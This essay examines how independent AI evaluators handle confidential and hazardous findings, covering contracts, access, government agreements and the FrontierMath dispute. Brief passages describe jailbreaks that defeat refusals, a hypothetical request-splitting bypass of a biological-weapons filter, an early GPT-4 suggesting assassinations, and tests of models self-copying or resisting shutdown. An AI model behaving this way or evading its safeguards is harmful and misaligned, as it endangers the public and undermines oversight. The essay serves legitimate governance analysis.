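# How Independent AI Evaluators Handle Confidential Information and Dangerous Findings

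## What outside evaluators learn, and who has a claim on it

Third-party AI evaluators are outside organisations that test an AI developer's models or check its safety claims. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run their own tests before they release a model, for example to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Some also let outsiders run such tests, often on an unreleased model, under a contract that limits what the outsiders may disclose. The evaluator learns things that the developer wants to keep private, and occasionally things that would be dangerous if misused. But if the results stay secret, others gain little from the evaluation.

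How independent evaluators handle confidential information and dangerous findings became a prominent question only in 2026. According to CNBC (2026), evaluators occupied a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry until about August. By October, Anthropic and OpenAI had each pledged to give some of them a place inside the company.

### Who tests from outside, and why developers allow it

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) classifies assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the developer tests its own model. In a second-party assessment, a contractor tests it on the developer's behalf. In a third-party assessment, the evaluator is independent of the developer, ideally with no commercial or contractual tie to it.

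Under a strict definition, almost nobody who tests an unreleased model is a third party, because access requires a contract. Everyday usage is looser, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, even includes specialists a developer brings in to extend its own testing team, who look a lot like second-party contractors. The label is therefore weak evidence of independence. It is more useful to know who chose the tests and who has the final say over the report.

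The field is small. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, put it at perhaps a few hundred full-time staff, and most of the organisations have a speciality:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit with fewer than 50 full-time staff, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, AI research among them.
- Apollo Research looks for deception and "scheming", where a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend.
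- Transluce concentrates on methods that look inside a model as well as at its answers.
- SecureBio assesses biological risks, such as help with making a pathogen.
- Redwood Research studies how to keep control of models that may be working against the people who run them.
- Irregular is a security company that tests how good models are at hacking.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government institute with over 100 technical staff.
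- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its smaller American counterpart, inside the Department of Commerce.

UK AISI and CAISI test models by agreement with the developers and cannot compel them to take part. Their governments belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members also include Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

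Most of this testing is voluntary, so developers must expect to benefit from it. The Frontier Model Forum lists three uses. Outsiders can confirm that the company's own tests were sound, for example by checking whether a test of bioweapons knowledge measures more than ordinary microbiology. They can also study the same question with a different method, or supply expertise that the company lacks. Brundage and colleagues add commercial reasons, such as catching a flaw before it becomes a costly incident and reassuring business customers. They also point to weaknesses that UK AISI and CAISI found and developers fixed before release.

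Developers also have an interest in credibility. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". An outside result answers that objection only if the evaluator was free to report a bad one, and that freedom conflicts with the developer's interest in control.

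### How deep the access goes

What an evaluator learns depends on the access the developer gives it. The most limited access is through the public interface that customers use, where the evaluator sends requests and reads the answers. This lets it learn how the finished product behaves and whether clever wording gets around the safeguards, but not what the model could do without them. By this point, the model is also already on the market. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had only this level of access in January 2026.

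Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often put separate filters around them. For a test before release, they may lend an evaluator a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse, or switch the filters off. If the ordinary model declines to explain a step in making a nerve agent, the tester cannot tell whether it is unable to answer or refusing to. The tester can judge this much better with the helpful-only version. But lending it is risky. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a malicious evaluator who uses it for help with a cyberattack.

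Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. An evaluator who can read these reasoning traces can check whether a poor score reflects a real limit in the model's ability, and can look for dangerous reasoning that is missing from the final answer. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who have shared traces have tended to provide fixed examples instead of the trace behind every query.

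Checkpoints are saved copies of a model from different points in its training. By comparing them, an evaluator can find out when a capability or an unwanted behavior appeared, and so perhaps which stage of training produced it. The evaluator also learns something about how the developer trains, and may learn of a model the developer hasn't announced. Technical access can extend to the model's internal activity and the probability of each word it produces. Charnock and colleagues cite work that used these seemingly harmless probabilities to reconstruct details of a model's size and architecture.

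Access to internal documents and staff lets an evaluator learn about the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues' list of such sources includes internal test results, records of computing use, incident reports, board minutes, emails approving decisions, and interviews with the people concerned. With this material, an evaluator can judge whether a developer follows its own safety rules. In January 2026, they knew of evaluators receiving only some non-public documents, one staff interview, and a few attestations, in which a developer formally confirms a statement without necessarily handing over the evidence. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026, who work inside the developer, are an attempt to go beyond this limited access.

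How much evaluators can learn depends on how much time they have. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with only a week may find a worrying result and have no time to repeat it, which makes it harder to decide later whom to tell.

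### Four kinds of secret

The most obvious kind of sensitive information is the developer's trade secrets, such as a model's architecture, the mix of its training data, and its release date. Developers want to keep these from competitors, who could copy them. Evaluators pose an unusual risk because they often work for several rival companies, and Charnock and colleagues warn that they could accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Many trade secrets lose their value quickly, as a release date does once the model is released.

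Hazardous detail is information in a finding that would help someone cause harm or defeat a safeguard, such as the exact wording that gets a model past its biological-weapons filter. Regardless of who owns it, an evaluator withholds it from anyone who might use it, in practice nearly everyone, but has to give it to the few people who can fix the fault. Some hazardous detail, such as a method for growing a virus, stays dangerous permanently because nobody can patch it the way a developer can block a wording.

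Evaluators also keep their unpublished test items secret. If the questions leak into a later model's training data, that model may score well from memory, and the test no longer measures its ability. This is the one kind of information that an evaluator has reason to keep from the developer in particular, and Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for openness with exceptions of this sort. In its summary of the paper, UK AISI gives misuse and data contamination as the reasons for withholding information. Publishing the result and the method while withholding hazardous details or test items is usually called selective disclosure.

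Evaluators also see personal and customer data. At the Stanford workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, described attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data. An evaluator who reads user complaints inside a company will come across more. This information is kept secret to protect the privacy of the people it concerns, so the developer's consent is not enough to justify publishing it, and the evaluator's own colleagues may not be entitled to see it either.

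A single test transcript can contain all four, and the labels can be abused. A merely embarrassing result fits none of them, but a developer has an obvious motive to call it hazardous or proprietary to keep it from being published. Brundage and colleagues accept that some information is too dangerous to publish, but they judge, without measuring it, that such reasons fall far short of explaining how little developers and evaluators report. Outsiders can't easily check that judgment because they would need to see the missing material.

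### What the contract can forbid

Much of what an evaluator may share, and with whom, is settled before testing starts. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids the evaluator from revealing what it learns, with stated exceptions. These exceptions deserve the closest reading because they determine, for instance, whether the evaluator may warn a government.

Two further clauses govern publication. Under prior approval, the evaluator may publish nothing until the developer consents in writing, so the developer can stop a report simply by not replying. A redaction right is narrower because it lets the developer remove specified kinds of information before publication but not block the report. However, if "confidential information" covers everything the evaluator learned on the job, the developer can redact so much that the effect is the same as refusing consent. As a partial remedy, the evaluator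 can read the full text and say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable, as METR did with an Anthropic safety document. The two sides usually negotiate these terms case by case, and Brundage and colleagues found that regulators and the public rarely see them.

### One finding, several duties

An evaluator owes the developer what it promised in the contract and a chance to correct factual errors. Governments have a claim to findings that bear on national security or public safety. People whom a flaw could hurt, and companies whose products share it, have a claim to a warning in time to act on it. The public's claim is broader and vaguer. The Canadian AI Safety Institute says that policymakers, regulators, companies and consumers all use evaluation reports to judge risks, and it wants evaluators to maximise transparency by default.

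An invented case shows how these duties can diverge. Two weeks before a release, an evaluator working under an NDA finds that splitting up a request in a certain way gets it past the new model's filter, and that the model then gives correct help with growing a dangerous virus. The evaluator tries the same method on two rival products already on sale, and it works on both. The evaluator also knows from the developer's internal notes that the likely cause is a type of filter that uses less compute and speeds up responses.

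The developer should hear of this because it has to fix its filter, but the NDA forbids the evaluator from telling anyone else. Rival products are open to the same attack today, and the evaluator can't warn their developers without describing it. A good engineer might infer from that description how the unreleased model works. A government institute with biosecurity staff would want the full transcript, including laboratory advice that should reach as few people as possible. The public has no use for the transcript but has an interest in knowing that a model with this weakness is about to go on sale. Even a vague statement to that effect would show attackers where to look. If anyone doubts the finding, the most convincing proof is the set of test questions, which the evaluator needs to keep secret for testing the next model.

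Some of the conflict is about timing. Under coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security, the finder first tells those who can fix a flaw and tells everyone else after an agreed period. That would get the finding to the developer and, with its permission, to its rivals. It works less well if the developer blocks only the reported wording, declares the matter closed and keeps to its release date while the evaluator thinks the repair inadequate. The field also had no settled procedure when the workshop met in 2024. Carlini told the Stanford HAI audience that security testers have rules about whom to tell and when, but that he had none for AI flaws. He said it was unclear whom to inform when a flaw also affected other companies building on the same model. A year later, Bommasani and colleagues noted that tricks that work on one model often work on others, and that there was no channel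 for warning everyone who needed to know.

### Why the evaluator's hand is weak

Whatever the merits of these claims, the developer controls access to the model. Bommasani and colleagues report that terms of service for public products often prohibit safety research, so researchers who demonstrate a flaw risk a ban or even legal action. If the model is unreleased, the developer can simply leave the evaluator out of the next round of testing. Brundage and colleagues reason that evaluators may therefore feel pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could lose them future access. The same reasoning applies to government institutes that test by invitation.

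Money is only part of the problem. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC what happens to an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" METR took no payment from OpenAI for a review of a security incident in summer 2026, and in August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. It can presumably do without any one developer's fees, but it still needs access to a model to test it.

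It is hard to say how often evaluators soften their reports. Brundage and colleagues describe an incentive to do so but, in discussing it, cite no case of an evaluator that did. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain from stronger rights of access. However, confidential contracts would tend to hide any case of a softened report.

Evaluators do have some leverage, because a developer that wants outsiders to believe its safety claims needs a judgement that could have gone against it. SecureBio has published reports on its pre-release tests independently of the developers and says it will continue to do so where necessary. An evaluator has the most leverage before it signs a contract, when it can still decline the work. It has less if another evaluator will accept the terms it refused, so Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement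 to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

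## 2023 to early 2025: private tests and the first government agreements

The best-known early tests took place in 2023, before anyone had worked out what evaluators should ask for, and the evaluator got little from the developers. ARC Evals (later METR), a small team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude could gather resources, copy itself and become hard to shut down.

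### The ARC Evals tests

At the time, ARC Evals described itself on its website as a partner of Anthropic and OpenAI, and said it might one day certify companies that had shown a commitment to safety. Anthropic went further and called ARC Evals' work on Claude an audit. These descriptions probably help explain why people came to believe that an independent body was monitoring the leading developers and would warn of any danger.

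METR later corrected the impression that it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. All of the work was under NDA. METR had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. METR also lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs.

These conditions would have had different effects. Suppose ARC Evals had found that GPT-4 could copy itself to a rented server and keep running there. Under the NDA, it could have told only OpenAI. With a right to disclose, it could have warned a government or the public if OpenAI did nothing, but it would have had to weigh a warning against its chances of testing the next model. A duty to disclose would have removed that choice, and ARC Evals could have told a developer that objected that it was required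 to disclose. Outsiders could also have taken its silence as evidence that it had found nothing it had to disclose. Under the NDA, they could infer nothing from its silence, because it would have been just as silent about an alarming result.

Giving evaluators a formal role in the release decision matters even if their findings are never published. The developer then at least has to have the results before it decides, and perhaps has to explain why it went ahead. Otherwise, it can read the evaluator's report after launch, or read it beforehand and proceed anyway, without breaking any promise.

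The lack of access limited what the tests could establish. OpenAI gave ARC Evals several early versions of GPT-4 but not the one it released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. ARC Evals also couldn't fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuning helps show whether a model that fails at a task lacks the ability or just hasn't been trained to use it. In the system card, the safety document published with GPT-4, OpenAI acknowledged that ARC Evals would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge these risky abilities.

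A right to publish would have been of little use without deeper access. ARC Evals could have announced that it had found no dangerous ability in a weaker model than the one on sale, and many readers would have found this reassuring. Deeper access without a right to publish would have left OpenAI better informed, but not the public. To its credit, OpenAI did tell the public how limited the test was, but the evaluator could not have made that decision itself.

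Anthropic had a different complaint, that the evaluator also kept information from the developer. In *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), Anthropic reported that ARC had withheld details of its method to protect the integrity of the test. When Anthropic saw the final report, it realized that it could have helped ARC bring out more of the concerning behavior if it had known what ARC was trying to do. Anthropic had also expected the collaboration to be straightforward, but ended up providing full-time science and engineering support at the expense of its own testing.

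I think this is a fair point about method, though a risky reason to share everything. Getting a model to perform near its limits is hard, and most of the people who know how to do it work for developers. But a developer that knows the test in advance can prepare the model for it. An evaluator could reduce that risk and still get some of the developer's help by finishing its own run first, then explaining the method and asking for help with a second attempt. That would take more time than evaluators usually get.

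The burden on Anthropic may also have come partly from ordinary logistical problems. Someone who appears to have worked on the evaluators' side later said that Anthropic was rebuilding its deployment systems at the time, which made it hard to keep the model running, and that both organisations kept changing their points of contact.

### Nathan Labenz and the GPT-4 red team

OpenAI had also recruited individuals to test GPT-4. One of them was Nathan Labenz, who worked at Waymark, a small company that makes video adverts with AI. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Labenz described what happened when he tried to take a concern further, in Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* He also gave a longer spoken account, which 80,000 Hours rebroadcast along with an interview.

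Waymark was an early OpenAI customer and got a preview of the model in August 2022. Labenz was so struck by it that he asked to join any safety review OpenAI had. The company put him on its "red team", a group of outsiders who try to make a model misbehave. He says the team had about 30 members, only half of whom did much, and that he worked on it unpaid for two months, 80 hours a week.

The first version Labenz tested would attempt anything. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, it eventually suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some. OpenAI then supplied a "safety" version with instructions saying it should refuse dangerous requests. Labenz found that very simple tricks got past the refusals. When he reported this, OpenAI's staff replied that they couldn't reproduce the problem, and he sent them more examples.

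Labenz told OpenAI that he thought GPT-4 was safe enough to release. He was worried about the model after it, because the company's ability to build powerful models seemed to be improving much faster than its ability to control them. He asked whether OpenAI had set any conditions for release. Staff told him that they had a plan but could not share it. He replied that he would have to tell someone above them, and as he remembers it, they neither encouraged nor forbade this.

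He first consulted a few friends in AI safety and told them roughly what the model could do. They advised him to go to OpenAI's board and put him in touch with a member. He was astonished to learn that this member had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. The board member promised to look into his concern. Soon afterwards the red-team staff called him to a video meeting and removed him from the programme, because another tester had told them he was talking to people outside OpenAI. The board member then wrote that the team had accused him of "indiscretions", and that the matter would stay inside the company from then on.

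Labenz had made two kinds of disclosure. He had described an unannounced model to friends outside the company, which is what a confidentiality rule normally exists to prevent, and that was the reason OpenAI gave him. He had also talked to a board member, which revealed nothing to anyone outside the company, but he reached the board member only through those friends. If the programme had named a senior person to hear testers' concerns, he could have raised his without telling any outsiders. He later made a similar point to OpenAI, warning that telling testers so little exposed the company to unnecessary risks. He says OpenAI acknowledged that it would do some things differently.

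OpenAI's system card confirms that outside experts tested early versions of GPT-4, but Labenz is the only source for the conversation with the board member, the reason for his removal and the note about "indiscretions". He names none of the people involved, and OpenAI does not appear to have answered his account in public. He admits that he has gone over the board member's words so often that his memory of them may be distorted. He could also only guess at the other tester's motive, which he thought was a fear that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build more.

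I still find the outline credible, partly because Labenz wasn't trying to make OpenAI look bad. He praised the company at length for what it did next, including launching ChatGPT with a weaker model and much better safeguards than he had seen. I find his suggestion that episodes like his help explain Altman's dismissal much less credible. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, noted that it was in some tension with what journalists had reported.

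Labenz waited more than a year to tell the story, and his reasons bear on whether evaluators hold back to protect their access. He had found that GPT-4 would play a con artist extracting personal details from a victim, even when the request said this was a crime. He reported this to OpenAI through the proper channel, retested each new version and wrote in again whenever it still worked. He didn't tell the public because he didn't want to give criminals ideas or damage his relationship with OpenAI, which featured Waymark on its website. An outsider couldn't have known which reason was stopping him. Labenz was a customer, not a professional evaluator, so the case shows only that the wish to protect a relationship with a company can help keep someone quiet.

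### What developers had promised

In July 2023, before Labenz spoke up, leading developers signed public, voluntary commitments at the White House. He took these to include independent audits of how models behave, but the companies had made a weaker promise of "external red-teaming" in areas such as misuse, social harms and national security.

Red-teaming differs considerably from a full evaluation. Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed the developers' record in May 2024 on his blog, AI Lab Watch. He described typical red-teaming as giving several specialists about ten hours each to see what they can get a model to do. An evaluation of dangerous capabilities uses standardised tests that an expert team may have spent 10,000 hours developing. A company could therefore keep its White House promise without giving an organisation like METR access to an unreleased model.

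Stein-Perlman found that METR seemed to have had no special access to models since its tests of GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, though many people in AI safety believed it had a standing arrangement to test models before release. The only recent case he could find of a developer giving an evaluator early access was Google DeepMind, which had apparently shared its Gemini models with the UK AI Safety Institute, as UK AISI was then called. That access was limited, because the models still had their refusal training and the testers couldn't fine-tune them. The testers could turn off the safety filters on one of the two models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Stein-Perlman first missed and later added as a correction.

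The companies' own policies committed them to little more:

- Google DeepMind said it would "explore how to appropriately involve independent third parties" in assessing and reducing risk.
- Anthropic mentioned external audits among its early thoughts about a future, more dangerous class of model.
- OpenAI said that qualified third parties would audit its scorecard evaluations, without saying that they would test models before release. In February 2023 it had called independent audits before release important and promised to say more that year. Stein-Perlman did not believe it had, apart from mentioning the GPT-4 test.

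Stein-Perlman had only public information, so he would have missed any test that the developer and the evaluator both kept secret. This weakens the finding less than it might seem, because outsiders could not have relied on secret tests, and developers have a reason to publicize outside scrutiny when they can.

METR thought developers' reluctance to share access and information limited testing more than the shortage of evaluators did, though it conceded that it couldn't promise thorough tests at short notice for every leading developer. Some of the work it had in mind, such as commenting on a company's draft testing plan, needed little labour. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that developers had one real reason for caution, since any outside tester might leak a release date, a new ability, or an example of the model misbehaving. But he thought that simply giving an evaluator the version users would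 get, plus one without safeguards, shouldn't be hard.

A second round of promises came that same month, at an international summit in Seoul. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on severe risks, and four more joined later. Under the agreement, they should "consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", with independent evaluators and governments given as examples of who might do the external ones. The companies only have to consider the results, and they decide when it is appropriate to do so. The sentence also doesn't cover what the evaluator may tell anyone else.

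Promises this loose are hard to break, and companies can also rewrite them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, judged that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments.

### A safe harbour for researchers without a contract

Most people who might find a flaw in an AI model have no contract with its developer and use the public product under its terms of service. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) summarise their study of seven developers, first published in 2024. They found, for example, that researchers were not allowed to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (get past their safeguards with clever prompts), even to find out whether the model posed a threat to national security.

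Many companies promise not to take legal action against security researchers who report ordinary software bugs in good faith. OpenAI, Google and Meta had made such promises, but these covered matters like unauthorised access to an account and generally didn't cover showing that a model would help to design a cyberweapon. Meta also reserved the "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so researchers planning to publish findings that would embarrass Meta couldn't count on protection.

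Klyman and colleagues proposed two protections. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company commits not to sue over good-faith research that follows established rules for disclosing flaws. In the United States, the legal threat to researchers comes mainly from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that restricts breaking digital locks. Klyman and colleagues point out that when OpenAI tried to get a lawsuit by the *New York Times* dismissed, it claimed that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

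The second protection is a technical safe harbour, which would stop companies from suspending vetted researchers' accounts or limiting how many requests they can send. Researchers need this because a company that has promised not to sue could still cut off their access halfway through a study. Both protections would cover research on any flaw in a general-purpose model, including answers that the company's rules forbid, as long as the research is otherwise legal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour.

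One objection is that a criminal can also claim to be doing research. Klyman and colleagues reply that anyone who breaks the law or ignores the disclosure rules loses the legal protection, and that a court can decide this afterwards. Deciding afterwards works less well for the technical protection, because the model may already have helped a malicious account holder by the time anyone finds out. Klyman and colleagues accept that some researchers may need approval in advance, and they suggest using independent reviewers because companies might choose friendly researchers.

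I think the condition itself is a more serious problem. The legal safe harbour protects people who follow established disclosure practice, and there was hardly any for AI flaws. Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face presented one possible procedure at the October 2024 workshop where Nicholas Carlini described his own uncertainty about whom to tell. Freedom to Tinker's account of the workshop describes Ghosh's scheme as an adaptation of the procedure for software bugs, with a process for settling disputes. That addition is useful because people can disagree about whether a model's answer is a flaw at all, which happens less often with a software bug that exposes private email.

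In response to an early draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model issues research" and, in limited cases, to academic work on model safety. Cohere, a Canadian developer, permitted deliberate stress tests and attacks on its models if researchers disclosed the results properly, but it made no explicit legal promise. Anthropic began paying for new "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many requests, in high-risk areas such as biological weapons and hacking.

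These measures differ considerably in how well they protect critics. Anthropic pays people who find the kind of flaw it asked about, which does little for someone investigating a question the company would rather avoid. OpenAI's change came closest to the proposal, but its scope remained ambiguous. In February 2025, Klyman and colleagues still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection, and the California report later that year described much the same terms of service.

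### The first agreements with governments

Governments could ask AI companies for more than individual researchers could, and in summer 2024 they began to get it. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June. It then shared the results with its American counterpart under a collaboration agreement between the two institutes, as Madison Alder reported, citing Anthropic. The American institute therefore received findings about an unreleased model before it had announced any agreement of its own with Anthropic.

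The US AI Safety Institute signed those agreements, one memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic, on 29 August. The institute, which became CAISI in 2025, was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after release. The institute would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements "in close collaboration" with UK AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes such memoranda as not legally binding, so either company could presumably have withdrawn without penalty.

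The arrangement seems to have changed at least what some people said publicly about testing before deployment. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had earlier told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. He now said the collaboration would let the institute "rigorously test" Anthropic's models before widespread release. In November the two institutes published a joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which showed that governments could publish at least some information about a test carried out by agreement.

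Much less is known about what they had to keep secret. The text of the two American memoranda does not appear to be public, and NIST didn't say in its announcement whether a company could block or redact a report, how long the institute had to keep information confidential, or which other agencies could see it. The UK arrangements were also unclear in 2024. British officials and the press had reported that developers had promised UK AISI access to models before release, but Stein-Perlman suspected that this was a misunderstanding of a summit meeting that had produced no specific commitments. He was puzzled that the companies hadn't corrected it.

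American agencies may have been able to share some test information with each other. In a 2024 memorandum with the Commerce Department, the Department of Energy (2024) agreed that NIST, both departments and the national laboratories could exchange information as their joint work on AI required. The laboratories employ nuclear weapons experts, so they are sensible partners for judging whether a model can provide dangerous information about those weapons. The memorandum doesn't say whether a developer's secrets may be shared with the results. That would depend on what the institute promised the developer, which hasn't been published.

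### Scale AI and results that developers could keep

In February 2025, the US institute made Scale AI the first outside company authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The two would design tests together, in areas that might include mathematics, reasoning and coding, and Scale would run them for any developer that volunteered. Scale AI said this would let smaller companies get tested too and spare governments the cost of building their own testing facilities. A developer could test its model once and, "if desired", share the results with institutes around the world.

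Those two words make the Scale arrangement a much weaker source of information for a government than the August agreements. An institute that tests a model itself learns the result whether or not the developer likes it. Under the Scale arrangement, the developer could see the result first and then decide whether to share it. Scale said the institute would use the data to inform standards and policies. But developers have a reason to share good scores and can withhold worrying ones, so the data could make models look safer than they are.

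Scale was also in an awkward position because its main business was supplying training data to AI developers, so it might end up testing its own customers. That doesn't mean its tests were poor. A developer that simply wanted to learn how good its model was may have preferred an optional, private test to a public one. Some private testing is better than none, but it shouldn't count as outside oversight.

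### What became of the government agreements

The August 2024 agreements continued in revised form under the next administration. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The two companies and the government had renegotiated their agreements to fit the priorities of the Commerce secretary and of President Trump's AI action plan.

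NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives a little more detail about who tests the models and what developers share under the revised terms. Developers frequently hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests, and a task force of experts from several agencies regularly gives feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. A developer that signs is therefore sharing with more of the government than a single small institute, and the model it shares could be dangerous if it leaked.

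Classified testing can also leave a developer knowing less about its own model than the government does. Anthropic had described this problem in 2023, after using testers with security clearances to look for national-security risks. Such testers may be able to tell the company what they found only in a classified setting, and the company can't easily fix a fault if nobody is allowed to explain it to its engineers. Anthropic wanted secure ways to pass on such findings and legal protection for companies that test for these risks.

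By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST did not say how many had led to a public report. It said the agreements supported information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding of AI within government, but did not mention informing the public. CAISI can publish its findings, as it did in its report on flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, but the published descriptions of these agreements don't specify who decides what is made public.

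## 2025: what evaluators' contracts let them publish

Until 2025, outsiders knew as little about private evaluators' contracts as they did about the government agreements. That year, a dispute over a mathematics test revealed some terms of one contract, and OpenAI published excerpts from others.

### FrontierMath and its undisclosed sponsor

In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, original maths problems for measuring what AI models can do. Epoch kept most of the problems secret so that they wouldn't end up in models' training data. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. They signed NDAs, and Epoch told them not to email about the problems or work on them in shared online editors.

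On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark that day to thank OpenAI for its support. The first four versions had not mentioned the company. In January, a contractor complained in a LessWrong forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the problem writers had never heard about the funding. The contractor also thought most of them had expected Epoch to keep the questions and answers to itself.

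Epoch then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it could see the questions and solutions except for a small reserved set. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. Epoch asked for that permission before the November announcement but received it only ahead of the o3 launch.

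The contract therefore let Epoch publish scores without telling readers what they needed to know to interpret them. OpenAI, whose model had the most impressive score, had paid for the test and had most of the answers. That is a conflict of interest even if OpenAI never misused its access, and nothing in Epoch's account suggests that it did. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

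OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Several people who replied to the post urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that this would help much, since nobody outside OpenAI could easily check whether the company had kept its promise. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by running many small experimental models on them to see which design changes raised the score.

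Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing who funded the work and how much OpenAI could see. Epoch later said that the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if Epoch was allowed to mention a sponsor but not name it, and Besiroglu did say that Epoch had told some mathematicians about funding from an unnamed AI lab. That restriction would explain why contributors were not told OpenAI's name, but not why some were not told about a company sponsor at all.

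Epoch's descriptions of the reserved problems also changed. Besiroglu wrote as though they already existed and allowed Epoch to check OpenAI's results independently, while Glazer said that Epoch was still developing them. Epoch's later statement supports Glazer's account, since Epoch said it was finalising 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

Besiroglu concluded that Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a non-negotiable condition of the deal. Epoch promised that future contributors would learn about industry funding and data access before they took part, and that it would tell the public about both without being asked. Epoch AI's 2026 benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and refers readers to a conflict-of-interest statement.

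### OpenAI's contract excerpts

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, published on 19 November 2025, describes the company's work with outside evaluators and includes three "illustrative" excerpts from its contracts for testing before release. The excerpts seem to come from at least two forms of agreement, because the first two refer to the evaluator as the "Supplier" and the protected material as "Confidential Information", while the third uses "Receiving Party" and "Proprietary Information". Any given evaluator may not have signed all three. The full contracts are not public and may contain clauses that change the excerpts' effect.

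Under the supplier contract, nearly everything the evaluator learns about OpenAI while doing the work is confidential, from its finances to its programming techniques. The evaluator's own "Work Product" and the terms of the agreement are also confidential. The exceptions are information that is already public, that the evaluator can show it had before, or that it received from someone entitled to share it.

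The excerpts don't define the "work product" that the contract makes confidential, but it presumably includes test results, transcripts and draft reports. If so, an evaluator's findings would be confidential from the moment it made them, even if they contained nothing that OpenAI had told it. Keeping the contract's terms secret could also cause a problem much like the one with FrontierMath, because an evaluator that published a report would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what the contract had allowed OpenAI to remove.

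The supplier contract gives the evaluator back some freedom to use its work for research, teaching and academic publication. The use must be non-commercial and must not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's written permission. The evaluator must also submit the work to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before publishing it, even if it contains nothing confidential. The published wording sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and doesn't list acceptable reasons for refusing.

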